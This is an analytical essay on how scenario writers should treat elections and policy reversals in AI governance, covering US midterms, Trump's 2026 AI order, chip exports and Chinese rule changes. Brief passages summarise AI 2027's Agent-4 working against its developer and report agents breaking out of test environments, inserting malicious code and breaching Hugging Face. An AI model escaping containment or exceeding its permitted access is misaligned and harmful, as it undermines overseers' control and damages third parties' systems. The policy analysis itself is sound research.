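A branch point is a dated event at which a scenario divides into different continuations. Elections are obvious candidates because their dates are known in advance. Americans will choose their next president on 7 November 2028, and the winner will take office on 20 January 2029. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term, so the president will change even if the governing party doesn't. Companies and foreign governments can start adjusting once they know the winner, but the winner can't change any rules until January. In the last transition, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI 76 days after winning the election.

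Leaders also leave without warning, through resignation, death or dismissal. Nine American presidents have died in office or resigned in about 237 years, a rate of 3.8 per cent a year. If that rate still held, the chance of an early departure in a four-year term would be 1 − (1 − 0.038)^4, or about 14 per cent. This estimate is crude, since the last case was in 1974. The vice-president who takes over usually belongs to the same party. Prime ministers are easier to replace, and Britain's Conservatives replaced theirs twice in 2022 without a general election.

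Company leaders can change even faster. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia amid a scandal on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board. Scenario writers can't predict the date of an unscheduled departure, so it works better as a shock that could occur in any continuation than as a dated branch point.

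### When an election deserves a branch

An election deserves a branch if the result would change what happens next. If strict rules have a 90 per cent chance under one party and a 10 per cent chance under the other, like the reporting duties in the earlier example, the two outcomes need separate stories. If the chances are 70 and 50 per cent, one story with a sentence about the difference may be enough.

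It also matters how close the election is. If p is the chance that party A wins, the result will on average move a forecaster's estimate by

average shift = 2 × p × (1 − p) × gap

where the gap is the difference between the two parties' odds.

| Chance that A wins | Strict rules if A wins | Strict rules if B wins | Estimate before the election | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
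| 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% | 14 points |

In the last row the parties are as far apart as in the first, but the forecaster already expects A to win, so expects to learn little from the result. An upset would still cut the estimate from 82 per cent to 10, so a writer who wants to test a plan against bad surprises might keep the branch.

Each two-way branch doubles the number of storylines to write, so a scenario that divided at the elections of 2026, 2028 and 2030 would have eight endings. Writers therefore have to leave some elections out, and the easiest to omit are those held after the decisions the scenario is about.

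### The 2028 election in AI 2027

Existing scenarios differ widely in how they treat elections. GO-Science left them out of its turning points, while players of Intelligence Rising faced one every second turn. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) falls somewhere between the two. It is a mostly month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds AI far more capable than any human.

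AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027, at a point its summary labels "Branch point: slowdown or race?" A whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which leads to human extinction. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, which leads to a new age of prosperity. The outcome depends on how two of the ten members vote, and none of the ten sits on the committee because of an election held during the story.

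Kokotajlo and colleagues don't mention the 2028 election in the race ending. By the middle of that year, Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, has nearly complete autonomy, and officials almost always accept its recommendations. The narrator says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. Election day comes eleven months later, so leaving it out is consistent with the plot.

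The slowdown ending does include the campaign. In March 2028 the vice-president is trailing badly, and most of the public wants AI development to stop. He runs on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence, but all the candidates promise much the same thing, help for people who lose their jobs and some mix of safety and beating China. The committee controls an AI that could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and it agrees to give both major parties equal access. In July the United States and China reach a treaty, which they will enforce by replacing their AI chips with ones that can run only approved systems. By September the vice-president leads by five points, and in November he wins easily.

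The election therefore does not change policy in either ending. In the race ending it comes too late to matter, and in the slowdown ending the incumbent party wins and continues its policies. The candidates in the slowdown ending have one real disagreement, over whether Congress or an unelected committee should control the AI. The vice-president's opponent favors Congress, but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explore what would have happened if the opponent had won. By January 2029 the chip replacement would have been well advanced, so a new president might have found the treaty hard to leave but could still have tried to replace the committee.

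AI 2027 does not mention the 2026 midterms, which fall within its timeline. It explains in a footnote that Congress cannot stop the AI companies because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and "too out of the loop". Legislators issue subpoenas when a memo leaks, and in the slowdown ending they pass payments for displaced workers, but the White House and OpenBrain make the important decisions.

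AI 2027 may be right not to branch on elections if its crisis lasts only a few months. But Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are unsure how fast events would move. In their central guess, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, but they think it plausible that this could take up to five times as long. The transition would then last until the end of 2031, and a slower version of the scenario would need branches for a presidential election, a change of president and another set of midterms.

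In Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026), by contrast, the election is central. Axios expects anti-AI candidates to emerge in both parties and add to a wider backlash. If that happened, both nominees would be promising restrictions, so the 2028 result might not matter much for AI policy. A scenario might then not need separate AI policy branches for each winner, even if the election was largely about AI.

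### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterms of 3 November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, the party won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. It also took six governorships from Republicans, giving it 30 and its first majority of governorships since 2011, and won full control of six more state governments.

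Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Two thirds told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

Other polls suggest that AI decided few votes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, points to an October survey in which less than 1 per cent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. In a Gallup ranking of 11 issues, they came tenth. The exit poll is consistent with this, because a voter can have several major factors but only one that matters most. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined 20 per cent of Americans naming AI as the country's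 most important problem by October 2027, and the real electorate was far below that a year earlier. Cato also notes that 21 of the successful data-centre measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. People who vote against a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bills and have no view on how companies test frontier models.

Two groups of donors spent heavily on the elections to influence AI regulation. Public First, which favours stricter rules and has funding from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million.

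| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled when NDTV Profit reported |
| Notable win | Scott Wiener, author of SB 1047, elected to the House | Defeat of Alex Bores, architect of New York's AI law, in a June primary |
| Notable loss | Bores, despite $15 million spent on his behalf | A Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, despite more than $4.1 million |

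Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its money, so the success rates don't show that it was better at picking candidates or persuading voters. Its winners also may not support the policies its donors want. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he came out in favour of the state AI rules its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". A scenario writer who counted seats by donor would get a poor estimate of future policy.

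### The FRONTIER Act before and after the vote

One bill shows more specifically what the midterms changed. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to publish how they judge and manage catastrophic risk. It defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

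In return, the draft would have preempted state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not on how people use them. The preemption would have expired after three years, so if Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, it would have come up for renewal in December 2029, during the next president's first year.

Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission also rejected the draft as a basis for "productive dialogue".

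Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

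On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal Act does. For example, if the Act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could require a report within three, which the July bill would not have allowed. A state that allowed 30 days would have to accept the federal 15. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not yet released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

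Technology companies have a real objection to a floor, since it would leave in place many of the differences between state rules that a single national standard would remove. The trade group CCIA estimates that full preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI.

Trahan's revision is not a policy reversal, because Congress had adopted neither version. The election doesn't fully explain the revision either, because Democrats had been attacking the preemption clause since June. But the election did change whose votes she needed. From January, Democrats will have well over the 218 votes needed to pass a bill in the House, so she won't need Obernolte's support there. The Senate and the White House will be harder to win over. Trump wants a single light national standard,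 so he has less reason to sign a bill that lets California go further. The revision may have made it easier to pass the bill in the House but harder to get it enacted.

### What divided government can change before 2029

The new Congress will meet in January 2027 and share power with Trump for two years. The table assumes that all Democrats vote together and every member is present.

| Action | Votes or authority needed | Democrats alone |
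|---|---|---|
| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | A committee majority | Yes |
| Block a federal law that preempts state AI rules | A majority in either chamber | Yes |
| Reject the president's nominees | A Senate majority | Yes |
| End debate on most Senate bills | 60 senators | No, 4 short |
| Override a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | No, up to 31 and 11 short |
| Issue or revoke an executive order | The president | No |

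Senate Democrats could lower the 60-vote requirement by changing the chamber's rules, but Trump could still veto bills. A binding federal duty on frontier developers before 20 January 2029 therefore needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Democrats have much more power to block legislation than to pass it. Trump's supporters could not get a moratorium on state AI laws through a Republican Congress in 2025, and they are even less likely to get one through a Democratic House.

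Some subjects have enough Republican support to get past these limits. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. The row over Nvidia strengthened a push, backed by the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House, to add tighter chip-export controls to the annual defence bill. That push began before any of the newly elected members had taken their seats.

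The 2026 midterms may have their largest effect in the states. Governors and state legislatures can pass AI laws without Trump's approval, and a Democratic Congress is unlikely to preempt them. A scenario that branches at the midterms could reasonably have the same federal executive policy on both paths but quite different state laws.

### Twelve doublings in a presidential term

Even a favourable Congress might legislate too slowly to keep up with AI. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the length of tasks that AI systems can complete had been doubling roughly every four months. If that trend lasted, it would double about six times during a single two-year Congress.

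| Period | Length | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election day 2028 to inauguration | About 2.4 months | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| One Congress | 24 months | 6 | 64 times |
| One presidential term | 48 months | 12 | 4,096 times |

METR's estimate of AI task length for February 2026 was 12 hours. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach roughly 5,200 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work, by the time the next president takes office 35 months later. This result is very sensitive to the assumed pace. Over a full presidential term, task length would increase by a factor of 4,096 if it doubled every four months, but only 64 if it doubled every eight. Task length is also only a rough guide to when governments will face a hard choice, because METR's estimates cover software work.

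Some people conclude from this pace that elections matter less than who is in office at a critical moment. In AI 2027, for example, the White House grasps what is happening in August 2027, and the committee votes within about three months. Voters could have influenced that vote only by choosing a different president in 2024, when few were thinking about superintelligence. If the crucial decisions come that quickly, a scenario writer should spend less time on the next campaign and more on the views of the president, a handful of officials and the heads of the leading companies.

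Elections decide who is president, and the president appoints officials. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that the real choice comes in the primaries, when each party picks its nominee, because candidates of both parties will talk about caution in the general election whatever they privately think. Neither party will have an incumbent president running. It also argues that anyone who wants a cautious president should be finding or persuading candidates before the end of 2027.

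A primary can affect AI policy as much as a general election. Suppose strict rules have a 90 per cent chance under one contender for a party's nomination and a 50 per cent chance under the other, and the party has an even chance of winning in November. The choice of nominee then changes the overall probability of strict rules by half of 40 points, or 20 points. A general election between parties at 70 and 50 per cent would change it by the same amount. But primary voters would have to tell the contenders apart, which is difficult if both have learned to say the same things about AI.

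Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about timing. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the critical decision falls in the next presidential term, and that the winner's identity would change the probability of a cautious decision by 80 percentage points. The 2028 election then changes the overall probability by 0.45 × 80, or 36 points, and clearly deserves a branch. If a writer is 90 per cent sure that the decision will come before January 2029, the same election can change the overall probability by at most 8 points. For that writer, it is more useful to ask whether the sitting president might change his mind.

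## The change of course inside the Trump administration in 2026

Trump changed his position on frontier models in the spring of 2026, while Republicans still controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. Within about two months, his administration went from avoiding any formal federal role in checking new models to setting one up, though he did not bring back Biden's reporting requirement.

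In July 2025 the White House published an action plan for AI, and Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order that aimed to get American AI systems adopted worldwide. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) cites the plan and Trump's December order against state AI laws as examples of his opposition to anything that might impede AI development.

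David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was a leading sceptic of government intervention. Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down because his time as a special government employee, a temporary appointment, had ended. He stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before they went on sale, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief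 economic adviser, went further and described a process in which models would be released only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

### The cancelled signing and the order of 2 June

The draft that reached Trump was much milder than that. Under the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that would get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. Another clause stated that nothing in that section of the draft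 authorised mandatory licensing.

The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

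Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing scheme in practice and slow American companies down. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reply that the drafters foresaw this objection and wrote a disclaimer to address it. They argue that without an order, the government would still get access to new models, but through private deals with no stable rules. They accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast-moving race, and cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model qualified and used the full 90 days, the government would have six under review at a time on average, compared with two under a 30-day window.

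Trump signed the order twelve days later as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the order on the night of 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

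The shorter window was the only substantive change. Access was voluntary in both versions, although some press accounts suggest that the May draft would have made it compulsory, and the clause on licensing is identical. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two texts "nearly identical". The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although many reports say that they end with its public release. If a company gave partners a model on 1 September and released it to the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public release.

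### From the summer's incidents to the December deadlines

AI agents then caused several security incidents. They broke out of test environments into other companies' systems and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of such incidents only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53.

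The incidents did not persuade Trump to support binding rules. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes him as strongly opposed to slowing frontier development and to any binding regulation. Instead, on 29 September he announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, risk reviews, outside audits and oversight by their boards. "They're going to police themselves," Trump said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

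On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning as the old one and leaves existing regulations unchanged, so AI companies' duties stayed the same.

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. But the detailed practices that federal agencies published a few days later were voluntary (Hoefer, *The Incident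 Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

Clayton said on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that his task force was considering mandatory incident reports. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline is in February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its report must also cover the possible harm from excessive regulation.

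To carry out the accord, the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord remained voluntary, but outsiders can now check whether each company has met its deadlines.

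### Was the June order a reversal?

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the June order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described it as a rehash of earlier proposals, including Biden's order, and said the White House had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (CyberScoop, *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*). The table compares what the two orders did about frontier models.

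| | Biden's Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Trump's Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duty under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary framework |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, as an interim test | Hacking ability above a classified NSA threshold |
| Testing | Developers disclose results of their own red-team tests | Developers may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days |
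| Reporting | Training plans, security measures and large computing clusters | None required |
| Permission to release a model | Not required | Not required |

Trump's order is the more ambitious of the two in one respect, because government experts can examine a model themselves instead of relying on its developer's results. Its scope is much narrower, though. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. A developer could also work out for itself whether it had passed 10^26 operations, but it has to ask the government whether a model meets a classified threshold.

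The June order is not a reversal under the definition used earlier, because it did not restore the Biden reporting duty that Trump abolished in January 2025. Nor did Trump abandon a rule against federal testing, since the Commerce Department had signed voluntary testing agreements with leading developers through CAISI before the draft order leaked. Warner is right that the White House returned to a problem it had neglected, but it chose a much weaker measure than Biden's.

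The order was still a change of direction, since federal involvement with frontier models shrank in 2025 and grew in 2026. It adds to the volatility of American AI policy but does not count as a reversal. The cancellation on 21 May was not a reversal either, because Trump had not yet adopted the draft.

The licensing clause in the June order doesn't mention reporting, so Clayton's task force could recommend mandatory incident reports without contradicting it. Such a requirement would be new to federal policy and would not reverse the January 2025 decision.

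### Why the White House changed course

A capability shock is sudden evidence that AI systems can do something dangerous. If one caused the change, we would expect the White House to have acted soon afterwards and addressed that danger, whoever was advising the president. Much of this happened. Officials were planning an order within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and its provisions on models cover only hacking. Even Sacks said he understood the order to apply to models with a major jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not to every new version.

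The administration's treatment of Anthropic also changed. Earlier in 2026 it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. By early May officials were writing guidance to let agencies adopt the company's new models despite the label.

But a capability shock cannot explain the retreat on 21 May, because Mythos was just as capable that day as on 2 June. The shock also didn't determine how the administration would respond, since officials considered options ranging from approval of each model to voluntary access within the same month.

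The retreat is easier to explain by looking at who was advising Trump. Sacks had left his post before officials began work on the order, but in May he and other opponents reached Trump, who then dropped it. Trump signed a shorter version after Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross pressed him. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, so policy depended on whom Trump had spoken to last.

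It is hard to attribute the change to Sacks's departure because he stayed involved. He joined the decisive White House meeting on 1 June by phone and publicly called the 30-day window "a game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying releases. The charter of the Super Intelligence Force lists him as an outside participant, and Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that the council he leads will carry out its study of AI risks. If his departure had been enough to change policy, he should not have been able to stop the order in May. His departure and the Mythos announcement also came so close together that we cannot tell from timing alone which mattered more.

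Public opinion is the weakest of the three explanations for the June order. Voters in both parties were already worried about AI in 2025, when the White House was trying to remove constraints on the industry. Days before the cancelled signing, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives asked for mandatory tests, but Trump sided with the technology executives. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) stresses that much of his base favours AI regulation.

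Public opinion may have had more influence in September. In a Quinnipiac poll taken from 24 to 27 September, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI. Only 25 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Vietnamese report *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, published by Báo Hà Tĩnh. Worry about the midterms might well explain why Trump announced an accord and chose a more flattering name for the technology. But if voters were the main influence, we would expect binding rules before election day, and Trump offered none. Asked whether his support for AI and data centres could hurt Republicans, he shrugged and said he just had to do what was right.

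The White House may also have intended the order partly as a way to win votes in Congress for preempting state laws. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) quotes an industry source who said that Democrats had become more willing to negotiate over Trump's national framework since hearing of possible federal vetting.

The evidence best supports a combined explanation, in which Mythos's capabilities put testing on the agenda and the struggle between advisers determined when Trump would act and how much he would ask of companies. The effect of Mythos's capabilities is better supported because the evidence for it is public dates and the text of the order, while much of what we know about the struggle comes from unnamed officials with an interest in how reporters describe it.

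### Chip exports to China

The administration also changed its policy on sales of AI chips to China. In the table, the H20 is a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American limits, and the H200 is more powerful. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

| Date | Decision by the administration | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for sales of the H20 to China | Tighter |
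| July 2025 | Agrees to grant those licences | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | Issues an interim rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres | Tighter |
| 23 November 2026 | Adds the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List | Tighter |

Policy changed direction twice in about 20 months without an election changing control of the presidency or Congress. The July 2025 decision comes closest to a reversal because it largely restored the sales that the licence requirement had stopped, although the requirement remained.

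The November 2026 rule left the H200 decision in place but closed a different route to computing power. A Chinese company might still get approval to buy an H200 but would lose a way to rent chips it could not buy. The H200 decision had less practical effect than its scale suggests. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

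These decisions had different causes from the June order. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The November measures came during a scandal over Huang's links to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. They also came just after the Democrats won the midterms, but the scandal had broken five days before the vote.

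The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the proposals that members of Congress wanted to add to the annual defence bill, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. If its definition covered the H200, the Act would reverse the December 2025 decision. As a statute, it would also be much harder for Trump or his successor to undo.

### Policy change without a change of party

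Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 had assumed that federal AI policy changes only when control of the White House or Congress does. After Trump's first orders, the forecaster would have expected no new direction until at least January 2027, when the next Congress would meet. That forecast would have missed the June order, the task force and both changes of direction on chips. It would have been right that frontier developers would still have no binding federal safety duties in December 2026.

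A party-based model is therefore easier to defend for statutes and binding duties than for voluntary programmes or export licences, which an administration can change by itself. Even a modest chance each year that an administration will change these programmes or licences adds up over a term. If that chance were 15 per cent a year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one change in four years would be 1 − 0.85^4, or 48 per cent, whereas a party-only model would put it at zero. We cannot estimate the true rate from one administration, and a president with a more orderly way of settling disputes might change course less often.

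Changes like this are not scheduled in advance, so a scenario needs to specify conditions that would trigger them. For example, a writer might predict that if a new model shows a dangerous ability, the White House will propose a federal review within two months. The writer could then give separate odds for a strict review, a weak one and no review. On the evening of 21 May 2026, a reasonable observer could have considered no review the most likely outcome.

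## Policy swings in China and the European Union

Policy also changes direction where rival parties do not take turns in office. The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and Ursula von der Leyen has led the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, since 2019. Each has tightened rules on AI or technology companies and then retreated from some of them within a few years.

### China's crackdown on technology companies

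Chinese regulators mostly left large technology companies alone until November 2020, when they stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before the planned sale. On 24 December the antitrust regulator announced that it was investigating Ant's affiliate, the online retailer Alibaba, whose market value fell by more than $100 billion the next day. Four months later the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the company's shares rose 7 per cent because investors had feared worse.

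Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who has written a book on the crackdown, says in *How China Regulates Tech*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), that it lasted about 18 months, until the government clearly signalled in early 2022 that it was easing off. The crackdown cost companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, where Zhang says it had few, if any, positive results. In July 2023, China's second-ranking leader gave the big platform companies what Pekingnology called a "boost shot".

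The easing changed how hard officials pressed companies more than it changed the law, so it made Chinese policy more volatile but was not a clear reversal. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, still brought in rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, as the pressure on platforms was easing, and rules on deepfakes in January 2023.

### How China softened its rules on generative AI

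On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for services that generate text, images and other content. The final version followed on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. The table combines comparisons from the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

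| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment before launch | All services for the public | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people | Looser |
| Accuracy of training data | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take effective measures to improve it | Looser |
| Illegal output | Providers must stop it recurring within three months | Providers must stop, remove and report it | Looser |
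| Users' real names | Providers must require them | No specific rule | Looser |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,900) | No specific fine | Looser |
| Inspections | Providers describe their data and algorithms | Providers answer fewer questions but hand over the data and algorithms themselves | Mixed |
| Services based abroad | No specific rule | Authorities can have them blocked | Stricter |

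Companies and scholars pushed for many of these changes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), academics held roundtables and published suggested amendments, while the search company Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other agencies signed the final version. The National Development and Reform Commission, which is responsible for economic planning, signed second, a mark of influence in Chinese government. The commission had reason to worry, since the economy had grown only 3.1 per cent in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023.

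The draft had never applied to anyone, so softening it was not a reversal. Companies had more duties after August 2023 than before. Zhang describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement and says that no other country had one for generative AI.

The rules also gave companies a legal way to launch products. In February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms. By 4 September, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer their own services to the public. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. A scenario writer who counted only the duties in the rules would record a tightening in 2023, even though Chinese developers might have found it easier to launch products.

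The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The government chose to add to its existing rules step by step. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a fragmented set of laws, technical standards and rules for particular industries. Officials often try out a rule locally before making it national, as they have with self-driving cars. Like SB 1047, the general law never became binding, so shelving it did not reverse an existing policy.

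### Two explanations of the Chinese cycle

Zhang attributes the swings to officials answering to the leaders above them and having little to fear from courts. While the leaders favour an industry, or their wishes are unclear, regulators do very little and problems build up. Once the leaders signal concern, agencies compete to show loyalty and do too much. Officials lose or distort news of the damage as it passes up the hierarchy, so the leaders find out late and change course abruptly. She sees the same pattern in China's sudden abandonment of its COVID restrictions.

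The delay in reporting can matter more than the leaders' intentions. Suppose a crackdown destroys $50 billion of market value a month, and the leaders would end it if they knew the loss had reached $200 billion. With immediate information, they would stop after four months. If reports reached them eight months late, they would stop after twelve months, when the loss had reached $600 billion, more than they ever intended.

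In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer put more weight on what the leaders want. They argue that the leadership seeks both control and growth, and that its priority depends on how strong it believes China to be. Leaders are freer to impose control when Chinese AI seems to be doing well and the economy is growing, and they loosen the rules to help companies catch up when China seems to be falling behind.

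| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Low: catching up | Growing at about 6.5% a year | Growth |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | 2.3% growth in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Control |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT's release | 3.1% growth in 2022, then a partial recovery | Growth |
| From early 2025 | High after the release of DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Unsettled |

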